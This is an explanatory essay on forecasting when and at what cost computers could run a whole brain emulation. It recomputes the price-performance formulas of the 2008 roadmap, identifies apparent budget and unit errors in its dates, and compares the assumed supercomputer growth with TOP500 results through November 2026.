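# Projecting the date and cost of whole brain emulation from hardware price trends

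## What is needed to turn a brain's computing requirement into a date and a price?

Whole brain emulation, often called "uploading" in popular writing, means running a model of a particular human brain on a computer. A project would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run the software on a machine with enough speed and memory. If this worked, the model would behave essentially as the original brain did. Nobody has done it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds meaningful progress only in small animals such as the fruit fly and the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

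The field's reference document, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), came out of a May 2007 workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It lists what an emulation would need and estimates when computers could run one. People in the field call it the roadmap.

Of everything an emulation needs, computing hardware is the easiest to forecast. Businesses, scientists and gamers pay for faster machines whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain, and the price of computing has fallen fairly regularly for decades. So a forecaster can estimate how much computing power a brain model needs, look up how much a dollar buys today, and extend the trend until some chosen budget covers the bill. That takes four numbers:

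- C, the requirement, in FLOPS (floating-point operations, meaning sums on numbers with a decimal part, per second) or, for memory, in bytes
- P, today's price-performance, which is how much computing power or memory one dollar buys, adjusted for inflation
- D, the decade time, which is the number of years price-performance takes to grow tenfold
- B, the budget in dollars

### What counts as an emulation

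An emulation has to meet a stricter standard than a simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom treat the brain as a system with an internal state, a rule that carries the state from one moment to the next, and outputs that depend on the state. A simulation has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance, while an emulation also has to do so by the same internal rule. Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain behind it. An emulation would contain the memory itself, or would show that it was missing.

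Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the model stay within the range of what the original brain might have done under the same noise. It does not have to match the brain spike for spike, because even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs look nothing alike. On their account, the builders need an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes, but they do not need to know how the brain produces thought.

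Forecasters who mean something looser than strict emulation get a much lower C. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) summarises a 2005 estimate by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He put the brain at about 10^16 synaptic events a second, with 10^3 calculations for each, so emulation in the strict sense would take 10^19 calculations a second. He thought a thousandth of that, 10^16 calculations a second, would be enough for a machine that merely matched what each brain region does.

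### The formula

Suppose one dollar buys P FLOPS today. If price-performance grows tenfold every D years, then in t years a dollar buys P × 10^(t/D), and the budget buys B times that. The emulation becomes affordable when the total reaches the requirement:

B × P × 10^(t/D) = C

Divide both sides by B × P, take the base-10 logarithm (which counts factors of ten), and multiply by D:

t = D × log10(C / (B × P))

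The hardware date, today's date plus t, is the first year in which the budget can buy enough computing power and memory to run an emulation in real time. If t is negative, that date has already passed. The machine costs C / P today, and its price falls tenfold every D years.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea of taking the date to be when affordable computing power grows to meet the requirement. If the trend is a steady exponential, the algebra above gives that date. Sandberg's own curves eventually level off, and any that level off too soon never reach the requirement.

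Papers express price-performance trends as doubling times, yearly growth rates or decade times, where a decade time is the time taken for a tenfold gain. A tenfold gain is 3.32 doublings, so the decade time is 3.32 times the doubling time. If price-performance grows by a factor g each year, the decade time in years is 1 / log10(g). Doubling every two years means growth of 41% a year and a decade time of 6.6 years. A decade time of five years means doubling every eighteen months and growth of 58% a year.

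Suppose, for illustration, that a brain model needs 10^20 FLOPS, a dollar buys 10^10 FLOPS, and the budget is $10 million. The machine would cost 10^20 / 10^10 dollars today, which is $10 billion, or a thousand times the budget. If the FLOPS a dollar buys increase tenfold every five years, the machine becomes affordable after three tenfold increases, or fifteen years.

| Change to the example | Cost today | Wait |
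|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | 15 years |
| Requirement ten times higher | $100 billion | 20 years |
| A dollar buys ten times less | $100 billion | 20 years |
| Budget ten times larger | $10 billion | 10 years |
| Decade time of 6 years | $10 billion | 18 years |
| Decade time of 10 years | $10 billion | 30 years |

A tenfold error in C, P or B moves the date by D years, however far off the date is, and a twofold error moves it by 0.3 × D, or eighteen months in the example. Because the three numbers enter only as a ratio, errors in them can cancel or add up. A forecaster who sets both the requirement and the price-performance ten times too high still gets the right date by luck.

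An error in D is multiplied by the number of factors of ten between the machine's price and the budget. The example has three, so one extra year of decade time delays the date by three years. If the machine cost a hundred million times the budget, the same extra year would delay it by eight.

Sandberg and Bostrom used this property to excuse the roughness of their counts, on the grounds that another factor of ten adds only about five years. That is fair for one factor of ten, but the levels of detail they take most seriously span seven, or about 35 years at the same rate.

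The same calculation applies to memory, with C in bytes and P in bytes per dollar, and the later of the two results is the hardware date. This is a shortcut, because the budget has to pay for processors and memory together. In the worst case, each would use up the whole budget in the same year. Their combined cost would then be double the budget, which would delay the date by about 0.3 of a decade time (the time P takes to grow tenfold), an error most forecasters can accept.

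### Levels of detail

C is the number of things the model tracks, multiplied by the operations each one needs per update and the number of updates per second. All three depend on how finely the model divides the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, adapting a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala brought to the workshop, and they concentrate on levels 4 to 6.

| Level | What the model contains | Things tracked × operations × updates per second | FLOPS | Memory (terabytes) |
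|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking | Simple neurons that fire, joined by individual synapses | 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5, electrophysiology | Each neuron divided into thousands of electrical compartments | 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6, metabolome | Compartments that also track about a hundred chemicals | 10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |

Levels 1 to 3 are coarser and model populations, regions or whole modules instead of individual neurons. Levels 7 to 11 are finer and successively add proteins, single molecules and quantum states. The computing requirement reaches 10^43 FLOPS at level 10.

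The factors in the spiking row multiply to 10^19, but the roadmap mistakenly gives the total as 10^18. The roadmap's dates are based on 10^18, so that is the figure to use when checking them, but the discrepancy corresponds to a full decade in the projected dates.

Any choice of level assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that below some scale, fine detail affects the larger picture only in ways that a simple rule can capture. For example, software that emulates an old computer can ignore the currents in the original chip, because only the bits matter. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a cut-off, or where it would be, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible without one. Their case for levels 4 to 6 comes from an informal poll of the people at the workshop, two of whom were hopeful about coarser models while two others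 suspected that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list how much biological detail is needed as a central open question.

### What a FLOPS figure measures

A FLOPS figure means little without the precision of the arithmetic. A number stored in 64 bits has about sixteen significant decimal digits, one stored in 32 bits about seven, and one stored in 16 bits about three. Many chips, especially AI accelerators, perform far more low-precision operations per second than high-precision ones. A figure may also be either a peak speed, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy, or an achieved speed, which is the speed a real program reaches.

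LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, shows how much a machine's FLOPS figure depends on how it is measured. It took first place on the TOP500 ranking in June 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), kept it in November. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists a theoretical peak of 2.736 × 10^18 FLOPS. The machine reached 2.198 × 10^18 on the Linpack benchmark, which solves a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and 7.92 × 10^18 on a variant that also uses lower-precision arithmetic. It reached only 0.022 × 10^18 on HPCG, a test that depends heavily on moving data.

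The best of these results is 360 times the worst, a gap that would shift the date in the invented example by almost thirteen years. The spiking level requires 10^18 FLOPS, and LineShine reaches twice that speed on Linpack but only 1/45 of it on HPCG.

Brain models probably reach a much smaller fraction of a computer's peak speed than Linpack does. Each neuron connects to thousands of others, so a large simulation spends much of its time fetching synapses from memory and passing spikes between processors. *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* concludes that even a large rise in peak performance would make big simulations fast only with specifically targeted hardware advances and very restrictive choices of model. Dividing C by peak speed is therefore likely to give a date that is too early, by an amount that depends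 on the model.

The value of C is also based on real-time running, in which one second of the emulation's life takes one second on the clock. Neural simulations are often much slower. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 run on an IBM supercomputer, with 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses, that took 5,942 seconds to compute one second of activity. Closing that gap through price-performance alone would take 3.8 decade times. Sandberg points out that slower emulations need proportionally less computing power, so one running a thousand times slower than real time could be possible three decade times sooner, though he leaves this option out of his model. A slow emulation needs as much memory as a fast one, because it has as many synapses to store.

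### Hardware date and arrival date

The arrival date is the year in which an emulation first runs, which takes more than affordable hardware. Sandberg's 2014 model requires four things: enough computing power to run the brain at the necessary level of detail, a project with the budget to buy it, a technology that can scan at least one human brain at that resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The formula covers the first two, which set the hardware date. Sandberg samples separate dates for scanning and neuroscience and takes the latest of the three as the arrival date.

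That makes the hardware date the earliest possible arrival date, provided that C is right. Better algorithms could lower C. Sandberg and Bostrom cite the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose simplified neuron model needs 13 operations per simulated millisecond, against 1,200 for the standard Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the ion channels in the cell's membrane. The simplified model reproduces about as many kinds of firing behaviour. If it were good enough for an emulation, the reduction in that part of the computation would equal nearly two decade times of hardware progress.

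The price C / P is also a lower bound, since it covers only the purchase of the machine. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, so its electricity costs about $37 million a year at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

People who forecast the arrival of whole brain emulation directly tend to give much later years than hardware projections do. *What are memories made of?* surveyed neuroscientists on when someone would have emulated a human brain. Their median year was 2075 for 10% confidence, 2125 for 50% and 2200 for 90%. The roadmap's hardware dates for levels 4 and 5 lie between 2019 and 2068. The survey offered a fixed list of years with nothing between 2095 and 2125, so its median is coarse. It also asked only about arrival as a whole, so we can't tell whether respondents doubted the computers, the scanners or the neuroscience.

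## How did the 2008 roadmap calculate its dates?

Forecasters were extrapolating computer prices to the scale of the brain well before the roadmap. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?*, Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec both used computing power per dollar to judge how close machine intelligence was. Kurzweil's measure was when enough computing power to simulate a human brain would cost $1,000.

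Moravec worked out how many instructions a computer needs to do the retina's image processing, scaled that up to the whole brain, and got 10^8 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions a second. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom list both among eighteen estimates of the brain's speed or memory. The speeds range from about 10^12 to 10^28 operations a second. The highest comes from a proposal that protein filaments inside cells do the computing.

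The roadmap added a separate date for each level of detail, along with the price trends and formulas behind the dates, so anyone can recalculate them. For processing power, recalculating reproduces the column of dates for ordinary computers exactly, but the column for supercomputers is wrong by a factor of 100 in price.

### The price records

Most of the data come from John McCallum, who compiled prices and speeds for processors, memory and disks. Sandberg and Bostrom converted the prices to 2007 dollars and fitted exponential curves to them. They compared the results with a series by the economist William Nordhaus, which goes back to the calculating machines of the 1800s and draws partly on Moravec's data. They used the TOP500 ranking for supercomputers.

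| Trend | Decade time (years) |
|---|---|
| MIPS of single computers | 7.1 |
| MIPS per dollar (McCallum) | 5.6 |
| Linpack FLOPS per dollar | 7.7 |
| Standardised operations per dollar since about 1940 (Nordhaus) | 5.6 |
| Computing per dollar (Kurzweil) | 6.7 |
| Speed of TOP500 supercomputers, 1993–2008 | 3.7 |
| Working memory (RAM) per dollar | 4.8 |
| Disk storage per dollar, 1980–2005 | 3.5 |

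The 5.6 years for MIPS per dollar is the central figure for ordinary computers. To test this estimate, Sandberg and Bostrom refitted the curve to many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) and found a 95% interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years. They also fitted separate curves to 20-year stretches of the record. These estimates varied much more, clustering around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, with the slowest progress in the 1970s and 1980s. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that cheap home computers with weak processors may have lowered the average in those decades.

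From this they took 5.6 years per tenfold gain as a middle estimate, with a range of 3.5 to 8.7. Beside the final formula they mistakenly call this range a 95% confidence interval. It is the spread between periods of fast and slow improvement, whereas the bootstrap interval measures how well one straight line fits the whole record. The spread is more useful for a forecast, because a trend that ran at 8.7 years per tenfold gain for two decades could do so again.

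Brain models use floating-point arithmetic, but most of McCallum's figures are in MIPS, so the roadmap also had to convert MIPS to FLOPS. Across the machines with both figures, FLOPS grew roughly as MIPS to the power 0.89, so a tenfold gain in MIPS brought a bit less than an eightfold gain in FLOPS. Individual machines scattered around that line by at least a factor of 100. Sandberg and Bostrom call an exponent of 0.8 a safe assumption, but use 0.88 in the formula behind their dates.

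The roadmap also gives a version of the formula with an exponent of 0.8 that applies to the budget as well as to the passing of time. With $1 million and the same 5.6-year trend, that version gives a date of 2054 for the spiking level, 12 years later than the 2042 in the roadmap's table.

The supercomputer trend has a bigger problem: the TOP500 list contains no prices. The tenfold growth every 3.7 years was in the machines' speed. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that this outpaced single computers because the number of processors in each machine was also growing exponentially. More processors generally cost more money, so some of the growth probably came from buyers spending more. Sandberg and Bostrom had a price for only one machine at the top of the list, Roadrunner, a new supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that reached 1.026 petaflops (1.026 × 10^15 FLOPS) and cost about $100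 million. They took its price as the starting point and assumed that FLOPS per dollar would grow as fast as the speed of the whole list.

One price can't establish a price trend, and the other evidence in the same appendix points the other way. Nordhaus had observed that supercomputers seemed to deliver less performance per dollar than commodity computers. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that their supercomputer price is uncertain by a factor of ten or more at any given time. Their examples include Microwulf, a small home-built cluster that cost $48 per gigaflop (10^9 FLOPS) in 2007, and a Sun mainframe that cost more than $496 per gigaflop.

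The memory trend was the cleanest, but capacity was growing far faster than access speed. RAM access time took 18.9 years to fall tenfold, and disk access time took 29.3 years. Each pass through a full memory would therefore take longer as capacity grew. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this lag to push emulations towards many small processors, each with its own memory, but their dates don't account for it.

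### The two formulas

The dates for ordinary computers, which the roadmap calls commodity computers, come from this formula, where t is the calendar year and an MFLOPS is a million FLOPS:

MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (t − 2007) / 5.6)

In 2007 a dollar bought 2.33 MFLOPS. Dividing the 5.6-year decade time for MIPS by 0.88 gives a decade time of 6.4 years for FLOPS.

The supercomputer formula starts from Roadrunner:

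MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008) / 3.7)

Both supply P and D for the general formula. Sandberg and Bostrom chose one as a cautious estimate and the other as an optimistic one, and hoped the two would cover the likely range.

The roadmap also gives a third formula, for the speed of the machine in 500th place on the TOP500 list, at an expected cost of about $10 million. The speed starts from 8.996 × 10^6 in 2008 and grows tenfold every 3.92 years. The printed unit is FLOPS, but it must be MFLOPS, because the roadmap adds that more powerful machines offer up to a hundred times as much, and Roadrunner's speed is about a hundred times 9 × 10^12 FLOPS. With that correction, a machine of that rank would reach the spiking level in 2027, the electrophysiology level in 2043 and the metabolome level in 2055. The roadmap doesn't include these dates in its tables.

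### Rebuilding the dates

The budget in the tables is $1 million. For the spiking level, the commodity calculation goes like this:

1. The model needs 10^18 FLOPS, so each of the million dollars has to buy 10^12 FLOPS, or 10^6 MFLOPS.
2. In 2007 a dollar bought 2.33 MFLOPS, so price-performance has to improve by a factor of about 429,000, which is 5.63 factors of ten.
3. At 6.36 years per factor of ten, that takes 35.8 years, which leads to late 2042.

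The table lists 2042 because Sandberg and Bostrom drop the fraction of a year. The electrophysiology level requires an improvement of 9.63 orders of magnitude, which takes 61.3 years, and the metabolome level requires 12.63, which takes 80.4 years. The resulting dates, 2068 and 2087, match the table. The formula also reproduces every other date in the commodity column.

The same calculation doesn't reproduce the dates in the supercomputer column. With the same $1 million, the spiking level needs price-performance to improve from 10.26 MFLOPS per dollar to 10^6, which is 4.99 factors of ten. At 3.7 years per factor of ten, that takes 18.5 years and leads to 2026, but the roadmap gives 2019.

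| Level | FLOPS | Commodity, printed and recomputed | Supercomputer, printed | Supercomputer formula, $1 million | Supercomputer formula, $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 | 2019 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 | 2033 |
| 6, metabolome | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 | 2044 |
| 7, proteins | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 | 2048 |
| 8, states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 | 2059 | 2052 |
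| 9, location of complexes | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 | 2070 | 2063 |
| 10, single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 | 2111 |

Once the dropped fractions of a year are restored, every printed date in the supercomputer column is 7.4 years too early for a $1 million budget. That is exactly how long the trend takes to improve performance per dollar by a factor of 100. The calculation reproduces the printed dates if $1 million is assumed to buy all of Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million. The printed dates therefore apply to a budget of $100 million.

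The row for level 3 supports the same conclusion. It lists a requirement of 10^15 FLOPS and a supercomputer date of 2008, with a footnote about Roadrunner. This seems to treat Roadrunner as a machine that a $1 million project could have had that year. By the formula, $1 million doesn't buy 10^15 FLOPS until 2015. The 2008 date would also require a price of about $1 per gigaflop, roughly one-fiftieth of Microwulf's price a year earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate over whether consumer graphics chips had already reached $0.20 per gigaflop, but neither column uses those chips.

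This diagnosis is based on original arithmetic using the roadmap's printed formulas, not on a published critique. A short web search found no earlier mention of the mismatch and no correction. Sandberg's 2014 model refers to the same pages of the roadmap, but only for the computing requirements. He fitted new curves to different price data, so the mistake does not affect that model's dates.

The error in the printed dates affects the roadmap's dates for animal brains, which Sandberg and Bostrom derive by counting synapses. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so they subtract three decade times (the time for a tenfold improvement), which is 11 years in the supercomputer column and 19 in the commodity column. Subtracting 11 years from the printed 2019 implies that a $1 million machine could have run a mouse brain at the spiking level in 2008, whereas the formula gives 2015.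 The adjustment for a billion-dollar project starts from the same wrong dates.

The corrected gap between the two columns is smaller but still large, at 16 years for the spiking level. About three of those years come from Roadrunner's better starting price, and the other thirteen from the choice between 3.7 and 6.4 years per tenfold gain.

The spread within the commodity column is wider than that. Sandberg and Bostrom print a single year for each level, although their own range of 3.5 to 8.7 years for MIPS gives the following:

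| Level | Fastest trend (3.5 years) | Middle (5.6 years) | Slowest trend (8.7 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 2029 | 2042 | 2062 |
| Electrophysiology | 2045 | 2068 | 2102 |
| Metabolome | 2057 | 2087 | 2131 |

By the same formula, Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 calculations a second would cost $1 million in 2032 and $1,000, the price he uses as his yardstick, in 2051. This assumes that one of his calculations counts as one floating-point operation.

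### Slips in the requirements

The roadmap's requirements also contain mistakes. The factors for the spiking level give 10^19 FLOPS, but the printed figure is 10^18. Using 10^19 moves the commodity date from 2042 to 2049. Using 10^19 and correcting the budget moves the supercomputer date from 2019 to 2030.

The electrophysiology level has a units problem that shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. The table lists 10^3 operations per millisecond for each compartment, which is about what Izhikevich gives for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. That is 10^6 operations a second for each compartment, or 10^21 for 10^15 compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied by 10^4 time steps a second instead of 1,000 milliseconds, and got 10^22. The last row of the roadmap's list of brain estimates uses the same equations and number of compartments but gives only 1.2 × 10^18, because it uses the number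 of operations per millisecond as the number per second.

If the label "per millisecond" is correct, the electrophysiology dates move about a decade earlier, to 2037 for supercomputers and 2061 for commodity machines. But the label may be loose and the intended figure 1,000 operations per time step, in which case 10^22 stands. Since 10^22 is the published figure, it is the one to use when comparing the roadmap with other work.

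Sandberg and Bostrom deliberately left out the computing needed to simulate the body and its surroundings. They thought it would take at most several hundred teraflops (one teraflop is 10^12 FLOPS), well under a thousandth of the spiking level's requirement. They also assumed that algorithms would not improve, which they called conservative. They had too few large simulations to measure a trend in software, and those they had differed too much to compare.

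### The memory dates and how readers misused them

A separate table gives the years when $1 million would buy enough memory. The spiking level needs eight bytes per synapse, four to record which cells it connects and four for its state. The electrophysiology and metabolome levels need one byte per state variable. The table gives 2019 for the spiking and electrophysiology levels and 2029 for the metabolome level.

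The roadmap gives no formula for memory, but its dates, and its assumption that memory per dollar grows tenfold every 4.8 years, imply that a dollar bought roughly 25 megabytes of RAM in 2007. The memory dates are consistent with each other at that starting price, and the memory table shows no sign of the mistake in the supercomputer column.

The year 2019 appears three times at levels 4 and 5, twice for memory and once for supercomputers, which made the tables easy to mix up. One draft on machine intelligence, posted online for comments, projected that computers would reach the capacity for emulation by 2019 at the spiking level and by 2029 at the level of metabolites. But 2029 is the roadmap's date for memory. Its printed dates for processing power at the metabolite level are 2044 with supercomputers and 2087 with commodity machines, so the draft was at least fifteen years too early.

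A reader noticed and pointed out that the processing demands were higher. The reader's comment gave replacement dates of 2019, 2033 and 2044, from the table's supercomputer column. These were the right dates to quote from the table, but they included the factor of 100, and the comment did not mention the much later commodity dates.

### What the mid-century conclusion rests on

Sandberg and Bostrom conclude from the two tables that working memory will probably not be the obstacle and that speed is the more serious problem. Their main conclusion is that if electrophysiological models are enough, emulation of a full human brain should be possible before mid-century, with simple mammals one to two decades earlier. They call this conclusion rough, citing uncertainty about the number of states, possible software shortcuts and the future of Moore's law.

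Only the supercomputer column supports the mid-century claim. Its printed date for the electrophysiology level is 2033, while the commodity date is 2068. Correcting the budget moves the supercomputer date to 2041, which is nine years before 2050 instead of seventeen. The same correction moves the metabolome level from 2044 to 2052, after mid-century.

How soon $1 million buys 10^22 FLOPS depends almost entirely on how fast FLOPS per dollar grow. Starting from Roadrunner's price, reaching that point by 2050 requires tenfold growth at least every 4.7 years. The supercomputer trend of tenfold growth every 3.7 years is easily fast enough, but it reflects the size of the machines as much as their price. The middle estimate for commodity computers, 6.4 years, is much too slow. Of the 20-year stretches in McCallum's record, only the fastest would be fast enough after converting MIPS to FLOPS.

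The growth would also have to last for more than thirty years, which Sandberg and Bostrom knew was far beyond any industry plan. The semiconductor industry's own roadmap made fairly confident projections up to 2016 and listed the research problems to solve by 2022. For the period after that, they cite a 2004 study by Erik DeBenedictis, who expected heat to become the main limit for massively parallel machines and the existing technology to reach its end point somewhere between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS. The top of that range is a tenth of what emulation at the electrophysiology level needs, so such an emulation would depend on a successor to the technology of 2008 or on a much larger machine than DeBenedictis considered.

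The 2008 roadmap argues that computing had already kept its trend through several changes of basic technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. It adds that only about 15% of people owned a computer, which left large markets to pay for further progress. If chips stopped shrinking, it argues, parallel machines and mass production would keep prices falling, though more slowly. These are reasonable grounds for expecting computers to keep getting cheaper, but weaker grounds for expecting a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, because by the roadmap's own account growth would slow if miniaturisation stalled. At the commodity rate, the same $1 million would reach the electrophysiology level in the 2060s.

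## Has supercomputer growth kept to the trend the roadmap assumed?

The roadmap's supercomputer dates assume tenfold growth every 3.7 years, or 86% a year. Sandberg and Bostrom took that rate from the TOP500 lists of 1993 to 2008. In the eighteen years of lists since then, the speed of the fastest machine grew tenfold about every 5.5 years, and that of the 500th machine grew more slowly still. By November 2026 the fastest listed machine was about 44 times slower than the roadmap's trend implies.

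The lists test the trend in speed, but they still contain no prices, so they can't directly test the trend in FLOPS per dollar, which the projected dates depend on. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (2015), by the list's editors Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, reports that users have asked for more data, including costs, but that someone would first have to define consistently what to collect. If the fastest machines cost at least as much as Roadrunner's $100 million, though, FLOPS per dollar has grown no faster than the machines' speed.

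### Speeds from 1993 to 2026

The TOP500 list, published every June and November, ranks supercomputers by their speed on the Linpack benchmark. The speed of the first machine depends on a single purchase, usually for a national laboratory, so it can stay the same for years and then jump. The speed of the 500th machine changes more steadily and better reflects what ordinary computing centres own. The combined speed of all 500 reflects both the largest purchases and the ordinary machines. An exaflop is 10^18 FLOPS, or a thousand petaflops.

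| List | First machine | 500th machine | Sum of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 59.7 gigaflops | 0.422 gigaflops | 1.17 teraflops |
| June 2008 | 1.026 petaflops | 9.0 teraflops | – |
| Mid-2015 | 33.9 petaflops | 165 teraflops | 361 petaflops |
| June 2018 | 122 petaflops | 716 teraflops | 1.21 exaflops |
| June 2025 | 1.742 exaflops | 2.44 petaflops | 13.84 exaflops |
| November 2026 | 2.198 exaflops | 2.857 petaflops | 19.57 exaflops |

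The 1993 and 2018 figures come from Strohmaier's *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (2018), the 2008 figures from the roadmap, and the 2015 figures from the editors' paper and eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends* (2015). TOP500's *Highlights* (2025) gives the June 2025 figures for the 500th machine and the sum. The score of that year's leader, El Capitan, comes from the website Command Linux, and the November 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware.

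The decade time is the number of years between two lists divided by the number of factors of ten gained. Strohmaier marks a break in the growth of the 500th machine at June 2008 and in the growth of the sum of all 500 machines at June 2013. The calculation below uses the sum from November 2013, which eWeek (2014) put at 250 petaflops.

| Decade time (years) | Before the break | From the break to June 2018 | June 2018 to November 2026 |
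|---|---|---|---|
| First machine (break in 2008) | 3.5 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 500th machine (break in 2008) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 14.0 |
| Sum (break in 2013) | 3.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

These estimates use only the end points, but the editors fitted curves to all the lists up to 2015 and got nearly the same answer. They found growth by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008, or tenfold every 3.6 years. After 2008 the 500th machine's performance grew by a factor of 1.55 a year, or tenfold every 5.3 years. By their account, eleven years used to bring a thousandfold gain and now brought only a hundredfold one.

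The roadmap's 3.7-year figure fit the data well in 2008, but growth slowed almost as soon as Sandberg and Bostrom had measured it. The first slowdown came during a recession, so it looked temporary. The Next Platform (2019) noted that the slower growth had lasted well past the recession's end and that even the top-ranked machine's performance had begun to grow more slowly.

### How large the shortfall is

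Roadrunner reached 1.026 petaflops in June 2008. If the speed of the fastest supercomputer had grown tenfold every 3.7 years from then, it would have reached one exaflop in July 2019 and 98 exaflops in November 2026.

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first listed machine to reach an exaflop in May 2022. On the trend, that would have happened nearly three years earlier, and the fastest machine would have reached 5.9 exaflops by May 2022. LineShine, the leader in November 2026, reaches 2.198 exaflops, a speed the trend passed in October 2020, so the leader is six years behind. At the pace since 2018, the fastest machine falls another three years behind the trend with every tenfold gain in speed.

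The 500th machine has fallen further behind. The roadmap's formula assumed that its speed would grow tenfold every 3.92 years. Starting from the June 2008 list, that gives 450 petaflops by November 2026, about 157 times the actual speed and enough to rank ninth in the world, just ahead of Japan's Fugaku. The formula also projects that the 500th machine will reach the 10^18 FLOPS needed for the spiking level in early 2028. The actual machine is still 350 times too slow, and at its average pace since 2008 it would get there in about 2045.

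Supercomputers are still below the trend when lower-precision arithmetic is counted, though by less. El Capitan has the best score on the mixed-precision version of Linpack, at 16.7 exaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). That is about a sixth of the trend value for 64-bit arithmetic, the stricter standard that Roadrunner met in 2008.

The list's editors don't expect growth to recover soon. *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (Shah, 2024) reports that one of them, Erich Strohmaier, told a conference that year not to expect a ten-exaflop system by 2030. The roadmap's trend implied one in early 2023. Extending the growth in the top-ranked machine's speed since 2018 gives about 2031, which is consistent with his forecast.

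### Why growth slowed

Supercomputers get faster by using faster processors or more of them. Strohmaier and colleagues measured the two effects separately for new machines, excluding those with accelerators or other special processors. Until 2008 the number of processors per machine grew by 29% a year and the speed of each processor by 45% a year. Together these give growth of 87% a year, or a tenfold increase every 3.7 years, matching the roadmap's figure. After 2008 processor speed kept growing at the same rate, but the number of processors grew by only 7% a year. That gives the new, slower rate of 55% a year.

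Only the 45% annual growth in performance per processor could have made a FLOPS cheaper, so the 3.7 years is a poor measure of the price trend. If the price of a processor stays the same, 45% a year makes a FLOPS ten times cheaper in 6.2 years, which is very close to the 6.4 years in the roadmap's column for ordinary computers. About two-fifths of the growth that Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated (measured in factors of ten) came from building bigger machines.

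Strohmaier attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, The Next Platform reported in 2019. Under this rule, which the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974, engineers who made a transistor smaller could lower its voltage and current in proportion. Halving a transistor's area halved its power, so a chip with twice as many transistors ran no hotter, and each transistor switched faster. This stopped working in the mid-2000s because transistors leak current at very low voltages even when they are off. Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but doing so now added heat. Clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers put more cores (separate computing units) on each chip instead. In the editors' data, speed per core stagnates while the number of cores per processor rises.

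The end of Dennard scaling probably led builders to add processors more slowly because of the power bill. Once the power each processor draws stops falling, a machine with more processors needs proportionally more electricity and cooling. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that growth in parallel computing might soon conflict with energy, cooling and space requirements.

Much of the growth in supercomputer speed since then has come from drawing more power. Summit, which led the list in June 2018, drew 8.8 megawatts, and LineShine draws 42.2. LineShine is 18 times faster but draws 4.8 times as much power, so it does only 3.7 times as much work per watt. Over the same eight years, the efficiency of the list's most efficient machine rose from 18.4 to 73.3 gigaflops per watt, a rate of improvement of tenfold about every 13 years.

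At El Capitan's efficiency, the 98-exaflop machine projected from the trend for 2026 would draw 1.6 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Its electricity would cost about $1.4 billion a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. At the same efficiency, a 10^22 FLOPS machine for emulation at the electrophysiology level would draw 164 gigawatts. If efficiency kept improving tenfold every 13 years, that power draw would take nearly fifty years to fall to LineShine's 42 megawatts.

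Slower transistor shrinks may also have contributed to the later break, but they can't explain the first one, in 2008. The editors take Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, to mean growth of 59% a year. Processor speed grew by 45% a year throughout their record, from the mid-1990s to 2014, so it was already somewhat below that rate before 2008 and did not drop further then. A TOP500 commentary on the period after 2013 found no definitive cause but named the slowing of Moore's law as an obvious candidate.

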